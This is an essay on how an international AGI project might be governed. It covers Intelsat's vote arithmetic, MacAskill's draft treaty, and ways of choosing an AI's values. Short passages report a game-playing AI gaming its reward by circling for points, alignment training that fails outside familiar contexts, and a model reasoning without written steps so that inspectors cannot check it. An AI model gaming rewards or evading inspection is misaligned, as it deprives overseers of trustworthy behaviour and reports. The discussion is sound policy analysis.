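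The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), the British printing of the 1964 treaty, lists 19 prospective members with their quotas, which were also their votes. The American quota is 61.0, which brings the total to exactly 100. The minimum is then 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent, close to what Forethought reports, so 60.1 is probably 61.0 with two digits swapped.

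The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone, as long as other members with at least 8.5 votes were present. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the main budgets, large contracts and launches, needed more support. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5, which at the start meant a total of 73.5. All the other members together had only 39, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States. But the United States also needed the support of at least one European country, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them.

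If members had not agreed after sixty days, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes for some decisions about building the first global system. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, while Britain, with 8.4, fell just short on its own. According to Forethought, this rule stopped the Europeans from blocking a decision permanently.

The Banzhaf index shows how large the change was. Suppose the European countries voted as a bloc, as they had negotiated, with 30.5 votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan voted as another. At the 12.5 margin, the United States and Europe each have half the power and the other bloc has none, because its votes can never change the result. At the 8.5 margin, with the same vote shares, the United States has 60 per cent of the power and the other two blocs have 20 per cent each, so Europe loses more than half of its power.

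The need for a European vote was also less secure than it looked, because new members' votes counted towards the margin too. Once new members held about 4.4 per cent of the total, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to give the United States the 12.5 votes it needed without European support. All of them would have had to agree, which would have been difficult, but the Europeans could not rely on one of them refusing.

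Intelsat's committee made most of its decisions unanimously, as the treaty required it to try to do. This is some evidence that a dominant member can share decisions, but it is weaker than it seems, because a country that knows it will lose a vote has little reason to insist on one. The later agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent and added an assembly in which each state had one vote.

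### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed an AI project built on this model, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the plan and includes a draft treaty in plain English. He is confident that many of the details are wrong, but gives them so that people can criticise them. Unlike most other proposals, his is specific enough to check with arithmetic.

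The project would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence with one another: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips, but MacAskill leaves it out to improve the chance that China will join. He assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, but China, like any other country, could become a non-founding member by buying a stake and accepting the rules.

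Votes would follow equity, meaning ownership of the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The treaty would reserve 10 per cent for countries in good standing, including those that stayed out of the project but kept to its ban. Countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only countries would get votes.

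Most decisions would take a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. This is deliberate. Forethought's introduction to the series describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and letting the United States run the project day to day. On ordinary matters, the United States would have 100 per cent of the voting power as measured by the Banzhaf index. South Korea could argue its case, and the Americans might well listen, but its vote could not change the result.

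The plan guards against American control by requiring two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. These include limits on the model specification (the document that states how the AI should behave), when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights (the files needed to run it). If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need about 14.7 more percentage points of the vote to reach two-thirds. The other founders' 15 points would be just enough, but if their shares were roughly equal, all of them would have to agree. Otherwise the United States would need support from countries that had bought equity.

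But equity bought by companies and individuals would carry no votes. If they bought more than 22 points, the American 52 points would exceed two-thirds of the votes, and the United States could take every major decision alone. If they bought all 23 points on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5 per cent.

The reserved 10 per cent may not carry votes either. Seats on the project's board would go to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, but countries would receive the reserved equity without investing. Even if the rule counted this equity as investment, India's part of it would be only about 1 per cent, and nearly every other country's would be much smaller. Intelsat had a similar threshold of 1.5 per cent, which ten of the nineteen countries on its list failed to meet. Intelsat let those countries combine their quotas and share a seat, but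 MacAskill's draft has no such provision.

| Equity without votes | US share of the votes | Can the US pass major decisions alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.0% | No |
| The reserved 10 points | 57.8% | No |
| All 23 points for sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| Both | 77.6% | Yes |

If the reserved equity had no vote, companies would need to buy only a little over 12 of the 23 points to give the United States two-thirds of the vote. This could happen without any plan, because the companies would be buying the equity for the profits.

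The 23 points would go on sale in stages, and unsold equity presumably can't vote, so the United States would have at least 67.5 per cent of the votes until the first sale, which is more than two-thirds. The project might choose its first contractor and write the limits on its first model specification before then. A treaty could prevent this early two-thirds majority by counting all the equity, sold or not, but the draft doesn't.

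MacAskill's main text contains a much better safeguard. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The United States would therefore have to persuade five other founders, no matter how much equity was bought by companies. The draft treaty at the end of the same document requires only two-thirds of the votes. The missing condition may be an oversight in a rough draft, but leaving it out makes the safeguard much weaker.

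Suppose companies have bought all 23 points and the reserved equity has no vote, so only the nine founders vote. Under the draft treaty, the United States has all the power. Under the rule in the main text, a proposal passes if the United States and any five or more of the other eight support it. There are 93 such groups, and the United States is decisive in every one. Each other founder is decisive in 35. The total is 93 + (8 × 35), or 373, so the United States has about 25 per cent of the power and each other founder about 9 per cent.

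The figure of 25 per cent somewhat understates American voting power. The United States could block any major decision alone, while four of the others would have to act together. Requiring consent also makes proposals harder to pass. If each founder decided by tossing a coin, only 18 per cent would pass. Governments don't vote randomly, but a rule that stops one country from releasing a dangerous model could also stop the project from quickly correcting a bad decision. A treaty could reduce this problem by making it easier to halt a training run than to start one.

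### The case for a coalition of democracies

The nine founding countries have about 9 per cent of the world's population. MacAskill calls this "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and is not happy about it, but thinks it may be the only feasible way for several countries to govern AGI together. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), he and his colleague Rose Hadshar give further reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a project that every country governs. They hold these views weakly, and assume for the sake of argument that the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world.

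The first question is whether a global democracy is feasible, since it would require the United States to give up a great deal of power. MacAskill and Hadshar fear that if other countries push for one, the United States will build AGI alone, and the result will be close to autocracy. This is a serious argument, and anyone who wants votes allocated by population has to explain why an American president would accept 4 per cent of the votes.

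But what the United States would accept depends partly on what it needs from others. In 1964 the European countries considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but realised that they couldn't. Today only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and MacAskill lists withholding them among the threats that could bring the United States to negotiate. America's allies might therefore get better terms than 15 per cent between eight of them.

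The proposal has its own feasibility problem with China. If China bought all 23 points on sale, it would pay for almost a quarter of the project but couldn't block a major decision alone, because that takes more than a third of the votes. It would have no say in ordinary decisions. In return for this stake, it would have to give up building its own frontier models. Among the drawbacks Forethought lists is that a coalition is less likely than a UN-led project to include China, which creates a risk of racing or conflict. A coalition is easier to set up, but it may make it harder for the ban to work.

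### What the strongman figures show

MacAskill and Hadshar also worry that global democracy might lead to authoritarian rule. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by the military or by a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the LessWrong version of their note, lists eight such countries, which are all of the nine founders except New Zealand.

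The survey is from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which interviewed about 31,000 people in spring 2023. Pew's own summary figure, given in *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), is a median of 31 per cent across all 24 countries, which ranged from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. A median treats each country equally. The 64 per cent is probably an average weighted by population, in which India would count for about two-fifths of the total.

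Both methods are legitimate, and weighting by population makes sense if the question is how a world of equal voters would vote. But then the result depends heavily on one country, India, which has held competitive elections for most of its history since independence. China, which would matter just as much, was not in the survey.

The answers also don't show that people want to replace democracy. *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the same survey, solid majorities in all 24 countries called representative democracy a good system. The median was 77 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for a strong leader and 15 per cent for the military. People could approve of several systems at once, and many did. When Pew asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, no more than 1 per cent in any country suggested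 replacing it with something undemocratic. Pew did not ask them how to govern an international AI project.

Ghassim and Pauli's *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about governing the world. International majorities rejected a world government only when the question left its form unspecified and the researchers gave each country equal weight. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research*, large majorities in various countries supported a democratic world government that dealt with global problems such as climate change. Supporting a world government in a survey is easier than accepting one that has just outvoted your country. Still, the study makes it difficult to argue that most people outside the rich democracies would want a global institution to be authoritarian.

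### From one ruler to eight billion people

MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that representing everyone may add fairly little. Going from one ruler to a project that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by 10⁸, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. They conclude that avoiding autocracy matters much more than including everyone.

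They count in multiples because they care about the diversity of moral views. If many views have a say, some of the people in charge will probably be thoughtful, and the others will have to compromise with them. But a headcount is a poor measure of diversity, even though the first thousand people add more new views than the next thousand. A thousand people drawn at random from the whole world would probably disagree about religion, family and the state more than the 760 million people in the nine founding countries do, yet they would count for far less by this measure.

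Representation also protects people's interests, and for that purpose the multiples seem irrelevant. About 7.4 billion people live outside the founding countries. If the project charged more for its services abroad than at home, each of them would have the same complaint, and it would be little comfort that they made up only one order of magnitude.

MacAskill and Hadshar add that most beings who matter morally would have no vote under either system, because they are animals, digital minds or people not yet born. That is true, but excluding people who could vote now, such as Nigerians, needs a separate justification from excluding people who haven't been born.

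The comparison with autocracy is more persuasive, since almost anyone would prefer rule by nine democracies to rule by one man. MacAskill and Hadshar support it with a simple model in which each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to be an autocrat. If the leaders of n countries would have to act together to seize the project, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 per cent for four countries. The model assumes that these chances are independent, which is doubtful, since authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another, as they did in Europe between the wars.

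In this model, a coalition does little to prevent autocracy if one member can outvote all the rest, because the risk depends on how many countries it takes to control the project, not how many belong to it. Under MacAskill's plan, one country can control ordinary decisions, so the chance of autocracy is still 20 per cent. Major decisions require six countries under the rule in the main text, which lowers the chance to 0.006 per cent, but could require only one under the draft treaty.

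### Fixed weights

MacAskill and Hadshar would also fix each country's voting weight in advance. They expect that advanced AI could make very rapid population growth possible, through digital people or through artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. If voting weight depended on population, a country could take over the project by creating citizens faster than other countries. A country of 50 million that doubled its population every year would pass eight billion in its eighth year. The drafters of a treaty meant to cover superintelligence can't easily ignore this possibility, even though it sounds like science fiction.

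They also reject one vote per state, because it gives people in small countries far more power than people in large ones. They say around 100 countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. A country would need fewer than about 3.4 million people to reach that ratio, and the number of UN members that small is closer to 60, but the complaint is still fair.

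Fixed weights become unfair in a different way as populations change. The English village of Old Sarum sent two members to Parliament until 1832, centuries after most of its people had left. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that their weights could become very disproportionate too, which is one reason they want the first arrangement to be temporary. Under MacAskill's plan, the weights would be disproportionate from the start, since the United States would have more than three times as many votes as the other eight founders together, despite having fewer people than they do.

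A treaty could deal with artificial population growth without fixing voting weights permanently. Members could update the weights every ten years from a census, count only people born before some date, and limit how much any country's share could rise at each update. They would still have to decide whether a digital person counts as a person, and a country that had just created a billion of them would have a stake in the decision.

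## Whose values the AI would be trained to follow

The members of a single project would have to vote on how its AI should behave. AI companies already make such decisions, and each records them in its own model specification, so a teacher who finds one company's AI too preachy can switch to another. The project's specification would apply everywhere, whether the AI was tutoring children in Lagos or drafting laws in Oslo. Because of the ban, people who disliked it could switch only to weaker systems.

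A market doesn't handle the choice of values especially well, because a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, write the specifications and their users have little say. But nobody has to choose values for everyone, and people who doubt one company's AI can compare its advice with another's. A single specification would spread its mistakes everywhere at once, and people would have no rival system to help them notice.

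### Obedience, limits and interests

An AI's alignment target is the values, instructions or people it learns to follow. Choosing one involves three decisions: whose orders the AI obeys, which moral limits it keeps regardless of orders, and whose interests it considers. Similarly, a hospital pharmacist fills doctors' prescriptions, refuses to fill one that would kill, and works for the benefit of patients, who give her no orders. Making one of these decisions does not settle the others. An AI that obeyed a fairly elected board might still give no weight to foreigners' interests, and one that cared about everybody might refuse to obey anyone.

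Obedience can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) distinguishes following a person's instructions from doing what she intends, what she would ideally prefer, or what is good for her. In one of its examples, researchers rewarded an AI for its score in a boat-racing video game, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, thinks an AI should follow orders only within moral limits, as in John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they wish unless they harm someone else. The project would still have to decide who gives the orders and who sets the limits.

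### Obeying the governing board

The simplest option is to train the AI to follow the decisions of the project's governing board, which Forethought calls the most obvious approach. The board would also rule on cases that the specification left unclear and on changes to the specification. One advantage is that nobody knows how to write a specification without mistakes, and a board could correct them as they came to light. Governments could also replace their delegates, but they would have no similar control if the AI were trained to follow a moral theory.

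An AI trained only to obey would carry out bad orders as readily as good ones, including orders to fire on protesters. Rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation, and people sometimes withhold it. In Manila in 1986, soldiers refused to fire on crowds demanding President Marcos's removal, and he fled the country within days.

MacAskill's draft treaty would restrict what the AI obeys by setting limits on its specification. These limits would need a two-thirds vote to pass. The only example in Forethought's text would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

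This loyalty rule would prevent the most obvious abuse, an AI that serves one president. It would be less effective against a country that controls the board. Under MacAskill's voting rule, an AI that obeyed the board would mostly carry out American decisions, even without being formally loyal to America. The loyalty rule would also allow an AI to be loyal to all nine founders against everyone else. Because it covers only whom the AI serves, an AI that favoured no country could still help the board spy on journalists.

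Inspectors could test part of the rule by changing the names in a request. If the AI helped American officials plan a blockade but refused the same help to German officials, it would be favouring one country. This test would probably miss a loyalty that appeared only in rare circumstances, such as a coup.

The two-thirds threshold stops a bare majority from removing a limit, but it also lets just over a third of the votes keep a limit out. The draft has no provision for what happens if members can't agree on any limits. A simple majority, meaning the United States, would presumably decide the rest of the specification. MacAskill's main text reserves the higher threshold for "fundamental" parts, so members would also argue about which parts those are. For example, the Canadian government might see the AI's description of Taiwan's status as a detail, while the Chinese government would see it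 as fundamental.

The treaty could avoid some of this by including the first limits in its text. MacAskill's proposal already has members promise not to use the AI to violate any country's sovereignty. If they also trained the AI to refuse orders to do so, the promise would no longer depend entirely on their good behaviour. Members with two-thirds of the votes could still amend the treaty and retrain the AI, but they would have to do it openly.

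### A text negotiated by states

States could instead negotiate the whole specification, as they do treaties. This can work even among governments that disagree deeply. In 1948, for example, the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. A negotiated specification would be public, and governments would have endorsed it.

Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising basis for aligning AI because people can support them for different reasons. Some believe that human life is sacred, others that the state owes its citizens certain protections, and others that rights have a good record of preventing harm. The political philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus, and it doesn't require anyone to give up their religion or philosophy.

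The main objection is that states might agree on the words but not on what they mean. Gabriel cites a 2019 survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the documents differed substantially over what the principles meant and whom they applied to. "Fairness" might rule out only biased decisions, or it might also cover who gains and loses from AI. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa and Latin America were under-represented.

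Rights also conflict with government orders. In 2021 the Taliban government of Afghanistan barred girls from secondary school. An AI tutor may obey and turn an Afghan girl away if the right to education only forbids interference, but it should teach her if the right is to receive an education. Gabriel points out that rights against interference have wide support but leave many cases open, while rights to receive something give more guidance but have much less support. A negotiated text would probably affirm the right to education without addressing cases like hers.

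*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes the legitimacy of shared principles depend on first recognizing people's right to speak about them. A negotiation between governments would give that right to the Taliban before Afghan women, who would not be at the negotiations.

### How a committee can contradict itself

Even states that argue honestly and consistently can produce an inconsistent text. Suppose that three states with equal votes are deciding what the AI should do when a dying patient asks for help to end her life. They vote on two premises and the conclusion that follows from them:

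1. The AI should help any adult carry out an informed decision about her own life.
2. A terminally ill adult's considered choice to die is an informed decision about her own life.
3. So the AI should help terminally ill adults carry out a considered choice to die.

| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State B | Yes | No | No |
| State C | No | Yes | No |
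| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

State B doubts that a dying person can judge her situation clearly. State C thinks that some informed decisions are wrong to assist. Each state's view is consistent, but together they would adopt a specification that both commits the AI to helping and forbids it to help. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Such contradictions need not be rare. If every state answered each premise at random, with yes and no equally likely, a committee of three would contradict itself about 9 per cent of the time and a committee of nine about 20 per cent. Real governments don't answer at random, and someone would fix a contradiction this obvious. But a long specification contains hundreds of linked statements, and contradictions among them may not appear until a user asks a question that exposes them.

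The committee could vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows from them. The AI would then help patients die, even though two of the three states oppose it. The committee could instead vote only on conclusions, but the AI would then have a list of verdicts and no shared reasoning to apply to new cases. Whoever chooses the voting method therefore decides, in effect, whether the AI helps patients die.

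A higher threshold can help. If the two premises and the rejection of the conclusion each needed more than two-thirds of the votes, and all three passed, fewer than a third of the votes would oppose each one. At least one state would then have to accept all three, which no consistent state could do. MacAskill's threshold of exactly two-thirds is just too low, because each statement in the example has two-thirds support. An argument with five premises would need a threshold above five-sixths. Few controversial statements would pass at that level, and the unresolved questions would go back to the board.

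Weighted votes can also remove the contradiction, though less attractively. If one member has 52 per cent of the votes and a simple majority decides, the text will be as consistent as that member's own opinions. Voting methods also have a more general problem. Gabriel mentions the impossibility theorems that followed from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work, which show that any rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking violates some very mild condition of reasonableness.

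### What people would want if they knew more

Votes and negotiations may rely too much on what people happen to think now. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence should instead do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were "more the people we wished we were".

Yudkowsky's main example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is really in box B, so there is a clear sense in which Fred wants box B, even though handing him box A would follow his instruction. Yudkowsky extends this to moral failings. Suppose Fred also wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would not count killing Steve as something Fred wants.

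The AI would do this for everyone, taking into account how people affect one another as they learn and argue. It would act only where the resulting wishes agreed, and otherwise leave the choice open. Preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen. Strength of feeling would also count, so a firm wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. If the AI multiplied the number of people by the strength of their wish, each person in the smaller group would have to care more than six times as much, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much people care.

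The best argument for the idea is a thought experiment in which one's enemies build the superintelligence first. Yudkowsky imagines them as members of al-Qaeda who are sincere and worried about making a mistake. Advising them to adopt liberal values would be as useless as their advising him to adopt theirs. But each side might advise the other to work out what all of humanity would want on reflection, since each expects reflection to favour its own values. States that distrust one another might accept such a rule for the same reason. The rule also leaves room for moral progress, which a set of values written down in 1800 and never changed would not have done.

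People's wishes might conflict however much they learned, in which case Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. He also concedes that 80 per cent of humanity might, on reflection, vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refuses to rule this out with a bill of rights, because its author would be imposing his own morality on everyone, and he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. As a safeguard, he suggests that someone review the predicted outcome, with the power only to approve it or switch the system off.

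A treaty organisation would also have the problem that no government could check the result. Suppose the project told Indonesia that its people would, on reflection, want something that nearly all of them reject. Yudkowsky thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's deeper wishes while that person protests. He expects a superintelligence to be much better at working out those wishes, but Indonesia would have to trust the project about that.

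Nobody knows how to build such a system. Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky added a note saying it was already obsolete. He said he had confused a way of asking people what they want with a description of a good place to live. He now wanted the procedure only as a starting point, which people could use to replace it with something better. He has since advised against attempting the procedure with the first very powerful AI.

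### Principles that people with different moralities can accept

Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about morality. He argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else with evidence and argument. Building that theory into a powerful AI would therefore mean imposing it on people who had good reasons to doubt it. He would instead look for principles that apply only to AI and that people can each accept on the basis of their own moral beliefs.

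Human rights are one possible source of values for the AI. Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, an imagined situation in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks people in this situation would want AI to be safe and would forbid actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to keep some human control over AI and to oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.

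Philosophers who use this device don't always agree. Suppose that one policy gives nine people in ten a benefit of 10 and the tenth a benefit of 1, while another gives everybody 6. Rawls would have the people behind the veil choose the second, because the worst-off person gets 6 instead of 1. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they should maximise the average benefit, which favours the first policy, with an average of 9.1. A specification would need one of these answers, and the two sides have been arguing since the 1970s.

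Gabriel's third method is democratic. People could debate and vote on the AI's basic goals. Unlike a thought experiment, a vote would show that they had actually endorsed the principles. Surveys and trials of public input give some idea of what people would choose. But a vote first needs a rule about who votes and how to count, and Gabriel admits that choosing this rule may require an earlier rule, and so on without end.

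It is also hard to be neutral about what counts as fair. Gabriel's methods assume that people are free and equal, which someone who believes in rule by clerics or by caste may reject. It is probably true that every method excludes somebody and that his exclude fewer people than most, but those excluded would still live under the project's AI. Principles minimal enough for nearly everyone to accept would also settle little. For example, they might forbid the AI to help with a massacre but leave open what it should teach about divorce.

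### Several systems above a shared minimum

The project could deliberately leave those matters open. It could train one underlying model and let countries or individuals adapt it, as long as every version kept to a shared minimum, such as refusing to help build weapons of mass destruction. Iran and Denmark, for example, would not have to agree about blasphemy, and a bad choice in one place would do less damage elsewhere. People could also compare the results, which would restore some of the advantage of a market.

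Gabriel sees the appeal of AI that follows each society's own idea of justice, but gives three reasons why this can't be the whole answer. First, some practices are oppressive even where most people support them. Second, countries with decent but different moral views still come into conflict, and their AI systems might make these conflicts worse. For example, Egypt's AI and Ethiopia's AI could each conclude in good faith that its own country has the better claim to the water of the Nile. Third, advanced AI may be hard to divide by country, as the internet has proved to be.

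A national version would also tend to reflect the government's values, which would not help people who reject them, such as an atheist in Iran. Letting each person choose a version would help, but someone would still have to write the rules for how people's systems treat one another. Yudkowsky considers giving everyone an AI that follows only that person's wishes, and objects that this arrangement could never revise those rules or become a collective system, whereas a collective system could decide to switch to individual ones. It is also unclear what wishes a six-month-old baby's AI would follow.

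For everyday uses, this is probably the most practical of the five answers. States would have less to agree on, but they would still have to agree on weapons, surveillance and war, where agreement is hardest. The project's board would also have to decide whether a national version had broken the minimum, and could use that power to interfere.

### Whether there are moral facts

All five answers depend on people's beliefs or wishes, which could be mistaken if there are moral facts, meaning truths about right and wrong that hold whatever anyone thinks. Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist. Gabriel thinks this disagreement has limited significance for AI, because developers can align a system only with beliefs about value, not with value itself. That is true of the training, but the debate still affects how much people should expect from a fair procedure.

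If there are moral facts, a fair procedure can miss them. A fair vote of the world's governments in 1800 might well have permitted slavery, and that decision would have been wrong. If the project's leaders believed in moral facts, they would want a procedure that tended to find them. Majority voting can be such a procedure, according to an eighteenth-century theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time, and nobody can check which case applies to moral questions.

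If there are no moral facts, a fair procedure can't choose the wrong values, so its fairness matters more. A state that lost the vote could complain only that the vote was unfair or that it wanted something else. But no moral fact would require fairness either, so a ruler who didn't care about it would not be making a factual mistake. The case for a fair procedure would then depend on how many governments preferred it to the alternatives. Most probably would, since each has reason to fear a procedure run by its rivals.

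People who are unsure what is right have a reason to keep their options open. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present, given how many injustices seemed acceptable in the past. MacAskill's draft treaty would require members to replace the whole arrangement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues that people will design a better permanent system after more thought and with AI's help.

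Five years could be a very long time after an intelligence explosion, and the countries that controlled the temporary arrangement would have the strongest position in negotiating its successor. If members can easily improve the specification, they can also easily corrupt it, so they might reasonably make it hard to authorise anything irreversible and easier to change the rest. Even this isn't neutral, because a person who believes that abortion is murder will see an AI that waits for more reflection as permitting killing in the meantime.

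### Those without a vote

The specification might affect future people, animals and possible digital minds more than anyone, though they have no vote. Their case shows most clearly that considering someone's interests is different from obeying them, because an AI can give weight to a cow's interests without taking orders from the cow.

If the AI follows only the preferences of people alive now, it will give future people only as much weight as people today give them. Gabriel expects people to care less about those in the distant future, and thinks a specification based on moral principles could protect future people directly. But an AI that simply added up everyone's interests could justify terrible sacrifices now for a small benefit later. If a trillion people are still to be born, they outnumber the eight billion alive today by 125 to one. The specification would therefore need moral limits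 as well as a list of whose interests count.

Some governments have appointed officials to represent future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review and advise public bodies but can't stop them. Israel's parliament had a similar commissioner from 2001 and let the post lapse after one five-year term. Unlike the constituents of ordinary representatives, the people these officials speak for can never tell them they are wrong.

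Animals would need human representatives too. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and gave it two guardians, one chosen by the government and one by the river's Māori tribes. A project could appoint guardians for animals, but their job would be much harder, because people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food and few governments would sign a treaty that might let an AI object to this. Yudkowsky would begin with living humans and let them decide, on reflection, whether to include chimpanzees. This avoids a dispute at the start, but it leaves the decision to humans, who keep chimpanzees in captivity.

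The project would have a conflict of interest over digital minds. If its own AI systems could suffer, it might owe them rest, pay or freedom, all of which would cost it money. It would also write the specification for what those systems say about their experiences. If a model were trained to deny or claim feelings, its statements would not be evidence of whether it had them. Outside researchers could study models before that training, if the project let them in. Giving digital minds votes would bring back the problem of countries creating citizens to gain power, so any protection would probably have to begin as a moral limit on how people treat them.

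### From the text to the behaviour

Developers don't know how to reliably make an AI follow a set of written principles, even a perfect one. In one common method, people or other AI systems compare pairs of answers and choose the one that better fits the principles. The developer then trains the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial share of these comparisons, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. The model still learns from whichever answer a person chooses, and one person might prefer the answer that calms a frightened patient while another prefers the one that tells her the odds.

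The people making these comparisons therefore have considerable power over the AI's values. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this power "alignment discretion" and compares it to the discretion judges have. It proposes a way to measure this discretion and applies it to two public sets of comparisons to find which principles people put first in practice. It warns that unexamined discretion can create a false sense that a system is ethical. Judges at least publish their reasons, and a higher court can overrule them. A project could require similar explanations and review when its principles conflict, though this might involve a very large number of comparisons.

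Training can also fail to carry over to new situations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this often happens with alignment training. At Anthropic, where Lindsey works, attempts to shape the character of the company's Claude models have often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts. An AI might follow the loyalty rule in every conversation that resembled its training but break it while running a power grid.

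Inspectors would have to look for such failures in the AI's work. Razeghi argues that an audit based on a fixed set of answers can miss failures that appear only in answers the model writes itself. Reading the model's written reasoning would help, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Governments could therefore be unable to tell whether the AI was following a clause they had spent years agreeing on.

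## What people in different countries want from AI

Governments negotiating a specification would claim to speak for their people. Researchers and AI companies have tried asking people directly, usually by having them choose between answers or actions, because few people would read and comment on a long specification.

### Early attempts

In the Moral Machine, an online game, players decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, for example one old man or two children. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 on about 40 million decisions by players in 233 countries and territories. Players nearly everywhere tended to save people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength by country, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Players' own age, sex and politics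 made little difference. The researchers did not program any car with the answers. A German government commission had concluded in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by age.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early attempt to train a language model on public input. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers trained one model on the most widely supported rules and another on Anthropic's own rules. The two sets overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than the other and did about as well at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the text it used to train its commercial models. All the participants were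 American, so the trial couldn't show whether people in different countries would agree on the rules.

The PRISM dataset, also from 2024, drew on a much wider group, with 1,500 people born in 75 countries rating chatbot answers. It was meant as a resource for other researchers, not to change a particular model.

### OpenAI's study of its own specification

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of up to 20 difficult requests. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares their rankings with those of an AI model that OpenAI had told to apply its specification, the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and admitting uncertainty. People disagreed with the model mainly over political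 content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If the 80 per cent counts pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The ranking model was also trained on earlier data on human preferences, which OpenAI thinks probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Its agreement with people may therefore be partly unrelated to the text. The study looked for preferences that the whole group shared and left disagreements between participants for later research.

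OpenAI used the results to propose changes to the Model Spec and adopted some of them. For example, according to OwnYourAI's summary of the study, *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old text allowed "general" persuasive political content, while the new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the politician or party. This was more a clarification than a change. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, and many wanted erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI adopted neither proposal. It also didn't ask participants whether they approved of the final changes. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that "humanity should be in control" of how AI behaviour is shaped, but participants in this study could only advise.

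Changing the text a model is meant to follow doesn't guarantee a change in the model. *SpecEval* (2025) used AI judges to test 16 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's text 84 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79 per cent of the time, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old. OpenAI's study doesn't report testing whether the company's changes to its text altered ChatGPT's behaviour.

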